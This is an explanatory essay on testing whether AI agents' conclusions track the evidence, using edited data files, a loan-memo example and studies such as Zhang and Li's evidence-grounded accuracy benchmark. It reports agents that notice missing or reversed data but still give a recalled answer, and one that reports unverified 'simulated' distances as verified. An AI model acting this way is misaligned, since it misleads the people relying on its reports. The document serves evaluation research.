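# Telling a correctly unchanged conclusion from a templated one in AI agents' work

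## What an unchanged conclusion can mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, reading files, running code or calling other software before it delivers an answer. Evaluators often want to know whether that answer depends on what the files contain. A simple test is to deliberately change something in the files, which is called a perturbation or edit, and run the agent again. The agent's conclusion is the decision or answer it has to deliver, as distinct from the text around it.

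When the details of a task change but an agent's conclusion does not, the agent may have redone the analysis and found that the change does not matter, or it may have inserted the new details into a stock conclusion. The written conclusion can look the same in both cases.

### A loan memo

Suppose a bank has an agent write memos on commercial property loans, and its one rule is to approve a loan if the property's debt service coverage ratio, its yearly income divided by its yearly debt payments, is at least 1.25. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2009), a US regulator's manual that has since been replaced, calculates the ratio the same way, as net operating income divided by total mortgage payments (principal and interest). According to Wall Street Prep, a finance training firm, commercial real estate lenders widely recognise 1.25 as the minimum.

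Although real lenders look at much more than one ratio, here the rule is the bank's whole policy, so anyone with a calculator can work out the correct conclusion for any version of the file. A reference rule is a calculation or criterion that the evaluator fixes in advance to determine the correct conclusion.

In the original file, income is $500,000 and payments are $250,000, so the ratio is 2.0 and the agent approves. The evaluator then cuts income by 10%, to $450,000, and runs the agent again. Here are two memos the agent might return.

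> **Memo A**
> Net operating income is $450,000. The property's debt coverage ratio is 2.0, comfortably above the minimum of 1.25. I recommend approval.

> Memo B. Net operating income is $450,000. With debt payments of $250,000 the ratio is 1.8, against a minimum of 1.25. Approve.

Both memos quote the new income, both approve, and approval is correct. Only Memo B contains a new ratio. The ratio is a derived quantity, an intermediate result that the agent must recompute when the input changes, and the passing of a changed input through the analysis to whatever depends on it is propagation. Memo A shows an echo: the altered detail turns up in the output and has no effect on the analysis. (Memo A is easy to catch because the stale 2.0 is still in it. Had the agent left the ratio out, nothing on the page would give it away.)

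If income is instead cut by 40%, to $300,000, the ratio is 1.2 and approval is wrong. An agent that works as in Memo B will decline, but one that works as in Memo A will quote the $300,000, still give the ratio as 2.0, and approve. Its approval is a templated conclusion, one that comes from habit, memory or a stock pattern and that the supplied evidence does not determine.

An agent may also compute 1.2, write it down, and approve anyway, so that the change reaches the derived quantity but doesn't affect the conclusion. Zhang and Li (2026) call this general pattern "noticing without acting" in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, which tested agents on biology questions that came with data files. In one case, they asked which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, after deleting the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene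 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) gives good evidence that a new word in a model's explanation does not imply new analysis. Ismailov and Asanova took a programming problem about counting runs of non-space characters and replaced "characters" with terms such as "phonemes" and "morphemes". All six models they tested still wrote the program for the original problem, and one explained its work in terms of morphemes. Across their experiments, more than half of the explanations whose wording had shifted noticeably came with code that still passed the original tests. The jargon example is weaker evidence of error, because Ismailov and Asanova class these edits as ambiguous in importance, so the old program was not clearly wrong.

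Something similar happens in unedited runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19. In one such case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified. A language model annotated the runs without a check against human annotators, and the sample included only failed runs, so the counts are a poor guide to how often agents ignore evidence in general.

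### Four kinds of edit

What an unchanged conclusion is worth depends first on what the edit ought to have done.

| Kind of edit | Change to the loan file | Correct ratio | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Reorder the rows in the list of tenants | 2.0 | Approve |
| Sub-threshold | Cut income by 10% | 1.8 | Approve |
| Decisive | Cut income by 40% | 1.2 | Decline |
| Withdrawal | Delete every income figure | None | The file cannot settle it |

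A null edit should leave the conclusion and every quantity behind it unchanged. A sub-threshold edit should change the quantities but not the conclusion. A decisive edit makes the evidence support a different conclusion. A withdrawal edit removes the evidence, so the agent should say that the question cannot be decided from what remains.

Part of this scheme is old. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, distinguished invariance, which is whether answers stay the same under harmless edits, from equivariance, which is how answers respond to edits that change the meaning. It also noted that there is no easy general way to produce meaning-changing edits along with the correct answer to each. The loan rule avoids this problem, but it requires a very simple policy.

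Definitions tend not to distinguish sub-threshold edits from null ones. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to prompt wording, counts an edit as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. Zhang and Li define a null edit as one that leaves the supported answer the same, although the null edits they made only shuffle and rename things. Under either definition, a 10% fall in income could pass as null because the answer is "approve" both times. Treating it as null would waste the edit, because the ratio should still fall from 2.0 to 1.8, and Memos A and B differ only in whether it does.

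*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a simple example of withdrawal. One passage names the founder of a museum and another gives her birthplace. Deleting the second passage leaves the founder identifiable but not her birth city, so an agent that still names the city is giving an answer the text does not support. The agent succeeded on 92.21% of paraphrases, where it had to keep its answer, and on an average of 69.36% across four families of edits that changed the meaning. An evaluator who tested only paraphrases would have formed a much better impression of the agent.

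### Two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong

Setting what the conclusion should have done against what it did gives four cells.

| | The conclusion stayed | The conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|
| It should stay | Correct stability | Unwarranted change (error) |
| It should change | Missed change (error) | Correct change |

Declining the loan after a 10% fall is an unwarranted change. Approving it after a 40% fall is a missed change, and so is approving it once the income figures are gone. A change is correct only if the file supports the new conclusion. If the agent switches to "decline" when the file has no income figures, the file does not support that conclusion either. To account for this, Zhang and Li report a lenient withdrawal score that accepts any changed answer and a strict one that requires the agent to state that the data do not support an answer.

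After the 10% cut, Memo A, the echo, belongs in the cell for correct stability because the table sorts conclusions and Memo A's conclusion is right. An evaluator can determine only the column from the agent's output. To pick the row, the evaluator has to know what the evidence supports.

### Seven explanations

An evaluator who sees "approve" twice has at least seven explanations to consider, and more than one may hold at once.

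The most ordinary reason for an unchanged conclusion is a wide margin. The property's income can fall by $187,500, or 37.5%, before the ratio drops to 1.25. That is the tipping point, the size of change at which the correct conclusion switches, and a 10% fall is well short of it.

A conclusion may also stay the same because other evidence supports it. Suppose the evaluator strikes out a tenant who pays $200,000 a year, but a guarantee elsewhere in the file obliges the seller to make up that rent for the whole term of the loan. Income is still $500,000 and approval is still correct. Something similar happened when Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes and then deleted the gene behind the right answer. The agents measured the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and picked the fourth by elimination. That seems a fair inference in a multiple-choice question with one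 right answer, although Zhang and Li meant the deletion to withdraw the support for that answer.

Sometimes a conclusion stays the same because the evaluator's edit was flawed. If the evaluator lowers the income on page 1 but leaves $500,000 in the summary on page 4, the agent may reasonably take the lower figure for a typing error. Turk (2026) describes this hazard for patient charts in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*. The traces of an edit can be well hidden. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent discovered a swap from a file name in the header of a compressed file.

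An agent may also have good reason to distrust a sound edit. For example, the only evidence of the 40% fall might be an unsigned note from a rival bidder. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had agents play a senior associate on an audit. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million, and management offered an explanation for the gap. When agents in such cases had only management's explanation, their average estimates lay between 83% and 100% of the way from management's figure to the audit team's. When three corroborating documents came with the explanation, the estimates moved significantly towards management's figure in eleven of the twelve model settings. Auditing standards call for this pattern, since management's word alone is not sufficient evidence. Wang did not run a version without the explanation,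 so the result does not quite show that the explanation alone failed to move the estimates.

Distrust of the data can overlap with recall, where the conclusion comes from what the model learned in training. Zhang and Li moved the readings for the gene RHO from rods to cones, two types of light-sensitive cell in the eye. Claude Sonnet 5 found the gene highest in cones, decided that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods "from known biology, not from the RHO data". Zhang and Li grant that treating a surprising measurement as an error can be good practice, but they object that the agents did so selectively, for exactly the evidence that contradicted the expected answer. In the loan example, the equivalent is an agent that recognises a famous building and approves the loan on the building's reputation.

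An agent can follow a stock pattern without knowing anything about the particular case. A loan memo, for example, may end in approval just because most loan memos do. Ismailov and Asanova looked for such patterns by swapping a pivotal word in 50 programming problems, such as "max" for "min", and running the models' code against the tests for the original problem. A pass meant the model had returned the old solution. This happened 46% of the time when the function kept its descriptive name and 34% of the time when the name was neutral, so the name itself evidently prompted some of the old solutions. With the descriptive name, the models adapted at most 54% of the time, since broken code also fails the old tests. The models date from 2025.

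Last, a conclusion can stay the same by chance, because the same agent can produce different outputs on the same input (run-to-run variation). If an agent declines the 40% file seven times in ten, a single rerun has a 30% chance of approving it. This matters much more for some tasks than others. Zhang and Li found that two runs of the Claude agents on unmodified data agreed 98% of the time on their single-cell biology questions, but only 47% on four synthetic genetics problems.

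### The evaluator who does not know the field

An unchanged conclusion is not an error if the margin was wide, other evidence supported it, the edit was defective, or the agent had good reason to distrust the new figure. Recall or a stock pattern would need further argument to justify it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to know how far a figure must move before it matters, which documents take precedence, and how a competent professional handles a number that looks wrong. An evaluator without that knowledge can check only whether the new figure appears in the memo and whether the conclusion changed, and Memo A and Memo B give the same results on both checks.

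Even the loan case is harder to judge when the rule is less simple. If income is cut by 35%, the ratio is 1.3, so approval looks right. But under the Office of Thrift Supervision's manual, lenders should count typical management fees as a cost even if the owner manages the property, because the lender would have to pay them after a foreclosure. If the owner's figures leave out a $15,000 fee, income is really $310,000 and the ratio is 1.24. A lending officer would then see a missed change where a layman would see a correctly unchanged conclusion.

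An evaluator can also wrongly fault an agent for keeping its conclusion. Someone new to auditing could easily mistake the steady estimates in Wang's experiment for stubbornness. Published answers are not a safe substitute for expertise either. Zhang and Li could check 22 biology questions with a calculation on the data, and they dropped four of them because the original data did not support the benchmark's own answer. In one, two of the candidates were tied, and in another, the gene in question was absent from the files. An evaluator could have learned nothing from whether an agent kept or changed its conclusion on those four questions, and would not have known this without the calculation.

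There are three views on how to read such results. The first is that an agent that keeps its conclusion after a decisive edit has failed, whatever its memo contains, because the evidence no longer supports that conclusion. The second is that an unchanged conclusion is often correct, so the evaluator must first show that the edit was sound, believable and large enough to matter. The third is that the conclusion alone is not enough to judge whether the agent failed, and the evaluator must also trace the change through the analysis, for example by looking for the 1.8 in Memo B.

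## The view that an unchanged conclusion after a decisive change is a failure

People who hold the first view consider the loan file with the 40% fall in income an easy case. An agent that approves the loan at a ratio of 1.2 is wrong. It doesn't matter whether the agent misread the file, ignored it or remembered another building, because the bank ends up with the same bad loan.

The evaluator can reach this verdict from the reference rule and the agent's conclusion alone, without trusting what the agent wrote about its own reasoning. This is an advantage because the explanations in Ismailov and Asanova's experiments often changed while the program stayed the same.

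An agent's failure on the edited file also gives reason to doubt how it reached the correct answer on the original. Someone who gives an agent a file wants a conclusion that depends on the file. If the agent would approve at a ratio of 1.2 as readily as at 2.0, its approval at 2.0 was correct but did not depend on the ratio the bank supplied.

### Earlier work on images and text

Researchers studied this kind of error in image classifiers and reading-comprehension models years before anyone tested agents for it. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the methods and some of the pitfalls also apply to agents.

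Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, pointed out that a classifier can be not only too sensitive to changes that don't matter but also too insensitive to changes that do, which they called excessive invariance. To expose this second problem, they built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from its internal values to a picture. They took the values that determine the class from one image and the values that have no effect on it from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, yet the network gave it exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes as the first. An approximate version of the method produced the same failure in an ordinary network.

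Two years later, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a test that works without access to a model's internals. An expert takes an item from an existing test and makes small changes that usually change the right answer. The edited items form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right, including the original. In one grammar example, "with forks" belongs with "ate" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", but "with meatballs" belongs with "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test was consistent on only 17.3% of these sets. Because each sentence had only two reasonable readings, Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser could almost never change its reading when the phrase changed.

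To check whether the edited items were harder, Gardner and colleagues had researchers answer original and edited items that someone else had written, from four of their other datasets. The largest drop in the researchers' scores was 6.8 percentage points, so difficulty probably explains little of the models' drop on those datasets.

The reading-comprehension work searched for such failures more aggressively. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, used "undersensitivity" for cases where a meaningful change to the text should change a model's prediction but doesn't. They trained BERT, a language model of the time, on questions that included unanswerable ones, then searched for word swaps that left its answer unchanged and raised the answer's probability. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, the model correctly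 answered San Mateo with 98% probability. When the question named Robert Oppenheimer instead of Fort Caroline, it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

Welbl and colleagues swapped ordinary words in questions for others of the same part of speech, looking for swaps that didn't change the model's answer. They found one for more than 60% of items with a small search and for 95% with a larger one. These figures measure how often a determined search succeeds, not how often a model fails on a typical edit. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, only 51% of the successful swaps were valid. Most of the others were ungrammatical or made no sense, and 15% of the sample didn't change the correct answer, so the model was right to keep it. Swaps of names were valid more often, at 84%.

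Newer models show similar behaviour. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that models asked questions such as whether an animal has four legs were right every time on ordinary pictures but only 25.11% of the time on altered ones, such as a puma with five legs. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that average scores on elementary reasoning problems fell by more than 50% when the problems were changed slightly. It also raises the objection that a model may treat a small change as a typing error and answer the question the user seems to have meant.

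### Why a single run cannot settle the matter

None of this work involved agents that open data files and run code on them. Zhang and Li applied the method to such agents in October 2026, and their paper is the best evidence so far for the first view. They start from the argument that an evaluator who watches one run cannot tell whether the answer depended on the data.

Two agents could read the original loan file, run the same commands, compute a ratio of 2.0 and write the same memo approving the loan, yet respond differently to the file with the 40% cut. One would compute 1.2 and decline, while the other would still approve. An evaluator who sees only the original run must give both agents the same score, because their records are identical. Zhang and Li show that such a pair exists for any recorded run, so no score computed from the original run alone, even from its complete record, can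 determine whether the answer would follow the evidence.

Comparing an agent's accuracy with and without the data can show that the data helped overall, but not which correct answers depended on the data, because accuracy is an average over many questions.

The argument is sound but proves less than it seems to. The second agent is invented, and showing that it could exist doesn't show how common such agents are. An agent that has just divided $500,000 by $250,000 is surely more likely to notice a lower income than one that never opened the file, and an evaluator can learn that much from one run. The conclusion also depends heavily on Zhang and Li's definition of an evidence-grounded answer. They require the answer to respond correctly across different versions of the data but put no condition on the analysis behind it, so it is no surprise that one version isn't enough. Someone who thinks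 an answer came from the data if the agent calculated it from the data in that run would not accept this definition.

The same construction works against any limited number of reruns, because two agents could agree on five versions of a file and differ on the sixth. Gardner and colleagues accept the equivalent limit for contrast sets, which have "only negative predictive power". They can show that a model gets the boundary between answers wrong, but not that it gets it right. This is not much of a problem for the first view. If chance can be ruled out, one approval at a ratio of 1.2 refutes the claim that the agent's approvals follow the bank's rule, though no number of correct refusals would prove it.

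### How Zhang and Li measured the response to evidence

For each question, Zhang and Li used a calculation on the data as the reference rule and checked every edited version of the files against it. Their decisive edits are reversals, which make the data support another option on the list.

They define three rates over pairs of runs, with one run on the original data and one on an edited version:

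- Invariance is the share of pairs in which the answer after a null edit is the same as the original answer.
- The response to withdrawal is the share in which the agent changes its answer or states that the data do not support one.
- The response to reversal is the share in which the agent gives the newly supported answer. Moving to some third option does not count.

Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), combines correctness with the last two. Write E for the original data, W for the data after withdrawal and R for the data after reversal. Let a(·) be the agent's answer on a given version, k the benchmark's official answer, r the answer that the reversed data support, and flag(W) the event that the agent states that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. Then

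EGA = Pr[ a(E) = k and ( a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ) and a(R) = r ]

A correct answer therefore counts only if the agent also responds to the changes in the matching runs on the other two versions. In the loan example, the agent would have to approve the original file, decline after the 40% cut, and, once the income figures are removed, either stop approving or say that the file can't settle the question. A strict version of EGA accepts only that statement when the figures are removed. The formula leaves out null edits, so Zhang and Li report invariance separately.

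Zhang and Li took their questions from two benchmarks. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data driven biological discovery* (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced BAISBench, whose discovery section has 193 multiple-choice questions about the findings of 41 published single-cell studies. Zhang and Li used the 18 questions, from 13 of those studies, whose official answers their calculation confirmed. They took four more problems from GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) presents as a test of judgement in computational biology. Those four use synthetic genetic data with known answers, and an agent passes only if every number it reports is close enough to the truth.

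The experiment covered five models in three scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex CLI ran GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. Each of these agents did every version of every question three times. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran Sonnet 5 once per version. The agents had no web access and got the same prompt for every version of a question. Each also had to report its confidence and whether the data supported its answer, so an agent that had to choose one of four genes could still report that the data weren't enough to choose between them.

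### What the agents did

On the 18 single-cell questions, the three Claude Code agents were 95% accurate with the original data. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

| Agent | Accuracy on original data | Credit for the old answer after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
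| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | 72% | 67% | 39% |

The Claude agents gave the same answer after a null edit 98% of the time, the same rate as when they reran on the original data. So when their answers changed after a reversal, the evidence was almost certainly the reason.

The Claude agents followed the reversal in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the remaining runs, they chose a third option or gave no answer. Results varied widely between questions. On five of the 18, every Claude run followed the reversed data, and on two, none did. The agents followed the reversal most often on questions about which cell type expresses a gene (81%) and least often on questions comparing gene activity between conditions, such as healthy and diseased samples (17%,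 from only two questions).

The question about endothelial cells and PECAM1 shows how an agent can get a correct answer in different ways. Zhang and Li created the reversal by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, another listed gene, in every cell, which made PAX7 the correct choice. All 16 runs had answered PECAM1 on the original data.

| Runs | After PECAM1 was deleted | After the swap | Pattern |
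|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, but said the data could not decide | PAX7 | Derived |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1 | PAX7 | Elimination |
| 11 (the rest) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | Recalled |

Accuracy on this question was 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16. The two elimination runs evidently used the data, since they switched to PAX7 after the swap. After the deletion, they could still reach PECAM1 because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells. The eleven runs in the last row gave the same answer whatever Zhang and Li did to the gene.

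Across all 18 questions, fewer than half of the Claude agents' correct answers fitted the derived pattern. About a fifth looked like elimination and a similar share looked like recall. Some runs responded to withdrawal but not to reversal, or moved to a third option after the reversal. Zhang and Li stress that the labels describe patterns of answers. An agent in the "recalled" row may well have measured PAX7, disbelieved the result and gone back to PECAM1.

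Many agents noticed that evidence was missing. The Claude agents said that the data were not enough to determine the answer in 35% of withdrawal runs, but in 84% of those they still gave the official answer. One question asked about a gene that becomes more active in deep tooth decay. After Zhang and Li removed every deep-decay sample, agents in all three scaffolds reported that the file had no such samples but still answered VCAM1 because of what the gene is known to do. The agents also worked longer after withdrawal, with the median time rising from 30 to 49 seconds, and the extra work usually confirmed that the gene or group was gone.

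A similar pattern appears after the reversals. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict with the data, but only 13% of them claimed that the data fully supported their answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. An evaluator would therefore have learned something from the agents' reports that their answers didn't show.

The results were different on the four synthetic problems. The Claude agents usually failed them (Opus 5.5 passed 42% of the time, Sonnet 5 17% and Haiku 4.5 never), so Zhang and Li did not calculate evidence-grounded accuracy there. Instead, they checked whether an agent's answer on the reversed data was the correct transformation of its earlier answer, whether or not that earlier answer was right. In one problem, the agent had to estimate the difference between a patient group and a control group. Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87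 on the original data and −1.87 after Zhang and Li swapped the groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it failed both times even though it changed its estimate correctly in response to the swap.

The Claude agents' answers transformed correctly 53% of the time, about as often as two runs on the same data agreed (47%). So there is little sign that the agents kept old conclusions on these problems, where they had hardly anything to remember. The results are noisy, though. Two runs of Opus 5.5 on unchanged files always agreed, yet its answer stayed the same after a harmless reordering of the lines only 58% of the time.

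### How the graders scored the same runs

An agent that ignores reversed evidence is more worrying if the people testing it can't see the problem. Zhang and Li therefore used the same runs to test the benchmark's own score and two language-model judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Each judge read the question, the official answer, a shortened record of the agent's work, and the agent's final answer. As in normal use, nobody told the judges that the data might have been edited.

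Zhang and Li calculated the probability that a run that followed the reversal scored higher than one that ignored it, counting ties as half. A good grader would be near 1, and a grader that could not tell the two apart would be at 0.5. The benchmark score got 0.11, the Opus judge 0.12 and the GPT judge 0.10, so all three usually ranked the runs that ignored the reversal higher.

The benchmark scores the agent's answer against an official answer that the reversed data no longer support, so an agent that follows the data loses marks. On the PECAM1 question, the eleven runs that kept the old answer after the swap got full credit, and the five that followed the data got none. Ordinary users of the benchmark would not face exactly this situation, because the published data are unedited. But a correct answer on the published data still earns full marks whether or not the agent would have changed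 it if the data had been different.

The judges are more informative because they could see what the agents had done. In one reversal, Opus 5.5 wrote that it had chosen the gene HES1 "by ruling those out, not because the data show it". The Opus judge gave this run 6 out of 10, and gave 7 to each of the three VCAM1 runs in which the agent admitted having no deep-decay samples.

Zhang and Li then told the judges that matching the official answer was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. The probability rose to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge, and the VCAM1 runs dropped to 3 out of 10. The judges could evidently recognise much of the problem once told to look for it, but they still missed some cases where the evidence was gone. No human graders checked their scores.

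### How well the results support the view

The gap between 95% accuracy and 41% evidence-grounded accuracy overstates how often agents kept a conclusion they should have changed. Evidence-grounded accuracy requires a response to both edits, so an agent that works out a missing gene by elimination gets no credit, even if it then correctly changes its answer after the reversal. A better figure for this view is the 30% of runs in which the Claude agents kept the old answer after a reversal, which is still high for agents with 95% accuracy.

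The withdrawal results are weaker evidence because the agents had to pick from a list that did not include "the data can't tell". Giving them such an option cut the credit for the old answer by more than half. The reversals don't have this problem, because the newly correct answer was on the list.

Eighteen questions are also very few, and they are not a random sample of biology, since Zhang and Li needed questions that one calculation could decide. When they resampled the questions to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% interval for how often a model follows a reversal ran from 30% to 74% for Sonnet 5 and from 52% to 91% for Haiku 4.5. These intervals are too wide for the exact rates to mean much. But the intervals for all five models they analysed this way stay below 95%, so it would be hard to argue that any of them follows reversed evidence as reliably as it answers the original questions.

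Haiku 4.5 has the lowest accuracy in the table and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question correctly and have the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy. With only six agents, the correlation (a Kendall's tau of −0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1) is not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that more accurate models pay less attention to data. Part of Haiku's lead also comes from runs in which it switched to another answer after withdrawal without saying that anything was missing, which the formula counts as a response. Under the strict version, every agent falls to between 17% and 28%, and the less accurate agents still tend to score higher. Haiku did follow more reversals than any other agent, which it couldn't have done by changing its answers at random.

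Some apparent failures may not be failures, because two of the 18 questions allow a second defensible analysis. In one of them, the file records disease activity in several columns, and an agent could reasonably use a different column from the one Zhang and Li had in mind. No Claude run followed the reversal on that question. Leaving out both questions raises the share of runs that followed the reversal only from 61% to 65%.

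The hardest objection is that a good scientist might distrust data that contradict well-established biology. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a contradiction. They also point out that agents followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. On ten questions, hiding the gene names raised the share of reversals that agents followed from 58% to 93%, which suggests that they could read the reversed data when they had no prior expectation about the result. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) similarly found that, with the numbers held fixed, agents were more likely to affirm a claim they already considered probable.

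Those replies don't cover every run. When Sonnet 5 overruled the RHO column, it reported the measurement and its reason for disregarding it. On the first view, this is a failure like any other, because the data supported cones and the agent answered rods. But a biologist who received that answer would know what the agent had found and could check the column.

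## The view that an unchanged conclusion is often correct

People who hold the second view want the evaluator to examine the edit before blaming the agent. If the edit was defective or too small to matter, a good agent will keep its conclusion, and a test that requires a change will fail good work.

Most of what happens to a property shouldn't change a lender's decision. An agent that reversed its approval whenever a figure changed would be useless to the bank. On this view, an unchanged conclusion is the normal result, and an evaluator who expects a change has to give a specific reason.

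Some simple arithmetic makes the case stronger. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 edits that are meant to be decisive, but 20 of them are defective, so that the original conclusion is still right. A perfect agent will keep its conclusion on those 20 and appear to fail 20% of the time. An agent that misses 10% of the sound edits will appear to fail 28 times, and 20 of those failures will be the evaluator's. Let d be the share of defective edits and f the agent's failure rate on sound ones. If the agent rightly keeps its conclusion after every defective edit, then

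apparent failure rate = d + (1 − d)f

Better agents have a lower f, but d depends only on the evaluator. So as agents improve, defective edits account for a growing share of their apparent failures.

### Conclusions that survive many changes

In some sciences, a conclusion becomes more credible if it stays the same when some of the assumptions behind it change. Population biologists can't put everything they know about a species into equations, so any model they can solve contains assumptions they know to be false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) worried that a result might come from one of those assumptions rather than from the biology. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a core biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

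His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. Three of his models supported it. One had two separate habitats, another had a continuous range of environments, and the third added a simple genetic system.

Levins contrasted this with the claim that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. The claim follows from a standard equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population size, r its growth rate and K the size the environment can support. But if predators remove animals at a rate p, which adds −px to the right-hand side, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. One extra term can therefore reverse the result. Levins called the claim fragile and said that nobody could assert it as a biological fact.

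Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, found the same reasoning across the sciences and named it robustness analysis. A researcher derives or measures something in several independent ways, looks for what stays the same, works out how far the agreement extends, and explains where it fails. The benefit comes from independence. If each of m independent derivations has a probability p₀ of being wrong, the probability that they are all wrong is p₀ᵐ, which is one in a thousand for three derivations with a 10% chance of error each.

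Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006), which defends Levins against two critics, claims only that robustness analysis is a tool for confirmation or "something near enough".

Statisticians apply a similar idea to the choices researchers make in preparing data. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running the same analysis on every version of a dataset that reasonable choices could produce. They tried this on a published study which had reported that women's fertility and religiosity were linked in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The published p-value was 0.012, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur about 1% of the time if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant.

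That study's researchers had to decide, for instance, which days of the cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman who was dating one person counted as single. Steegen et al. found 120 reasonable combinations of such choices, and only 7 of them gave a significant result. In the original researchers' second study, 88 of 210 combinations did. Steegen et al. concluded that the effect was too fragile to take seriously.

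A multiverse analysis can also support a conclusion. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a study of whether first-born and later-born children differ in narrow personality traits such as risk taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of analyses showed no significant difference, so a sceptic couldn't easily blame the result on one convenient choice. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, explain that researchers need such checks because their choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory.

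An agent's conclusion can earn credit in a similar way. If the agent still approves the loan after the evaluator reorders the tenants, converts monthly rents to yearly ones and rewords the summary, its approval evidently doesn't depend on those details of presentation.

### When surviving many changes proves little

Agreement among analyses is much weaker evidence if they share a flaw. Wimsatt's example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

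Wade found five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption on its own made group selection look weaker. The biologists' twelve apparently separate reasons for doubt largely repeated the same mistakes.

A result can also stay the same because the method doesn't respond to what it is supposed to measure, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. Wimsatt credits the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske with a safeguard against this. Researchers should check that their measures agree for some reason other than "insensitivity to the variables under study".

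Fifty runs of one model share the same training, so their approvals aren't independent and the formula p₀ᵐ doesn't apply. An agent may also approve the loan each time without looking at the income. The evaluator has to find out whether the agent recalculated its result, whereas researchers running a multiverse analysis know that their software did so for every dataset and can see the p-values change.

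The analogy has a further limit. Levins changed his simplifying assumptions and Steegen et al. changed how they processed the data, but the question and the underlying facts stayed the same, whereas cutting the property's income by 40% changes the facts. Robustness analysis therefore supports crediting an agent for keeping its conclusion through null and sub-threshold edits, but not through a sound decisive edit. Rohrer and colleagues make the related point that when a multiverse analysis mixes several research questions, there is no reason to expect them to have the same answer.

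### Altered programs that behave the same

Software testers have struggled with a closely related problem for decades. To check how good a set of tests is, they make small deliberate changes to a program and run the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. A failed test shows that the tests caught the change. If every test passes, the tests may be too weak, or the mutant may behave exactly like the original program. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines an equivalent mutant as one whose code differs from the original but which behaves identically in every possible test.

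Suppose the bank has a program that approves a loan if the ratio is at least 1.25 and otherwise declines it if the ratio is below 1.25. Changing "below 1.25" to "1.25 or below" has no effect, because the program has already approved every loan at exactly 1.25, so no test could catch the change. Changing "at least 1.25" to "above 1.25" affects only loans at exactly 1.25, so tests that don't include that value will miss it.

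Both mutants pass, so their test results look the same. *Cerebro* (2021), a paper on choosing useful mutants, notes that a tester may never learn whether a surviving mutant is equivalent or just hard to catch. It also cites early research in which people misjudged about 20% of mutants.

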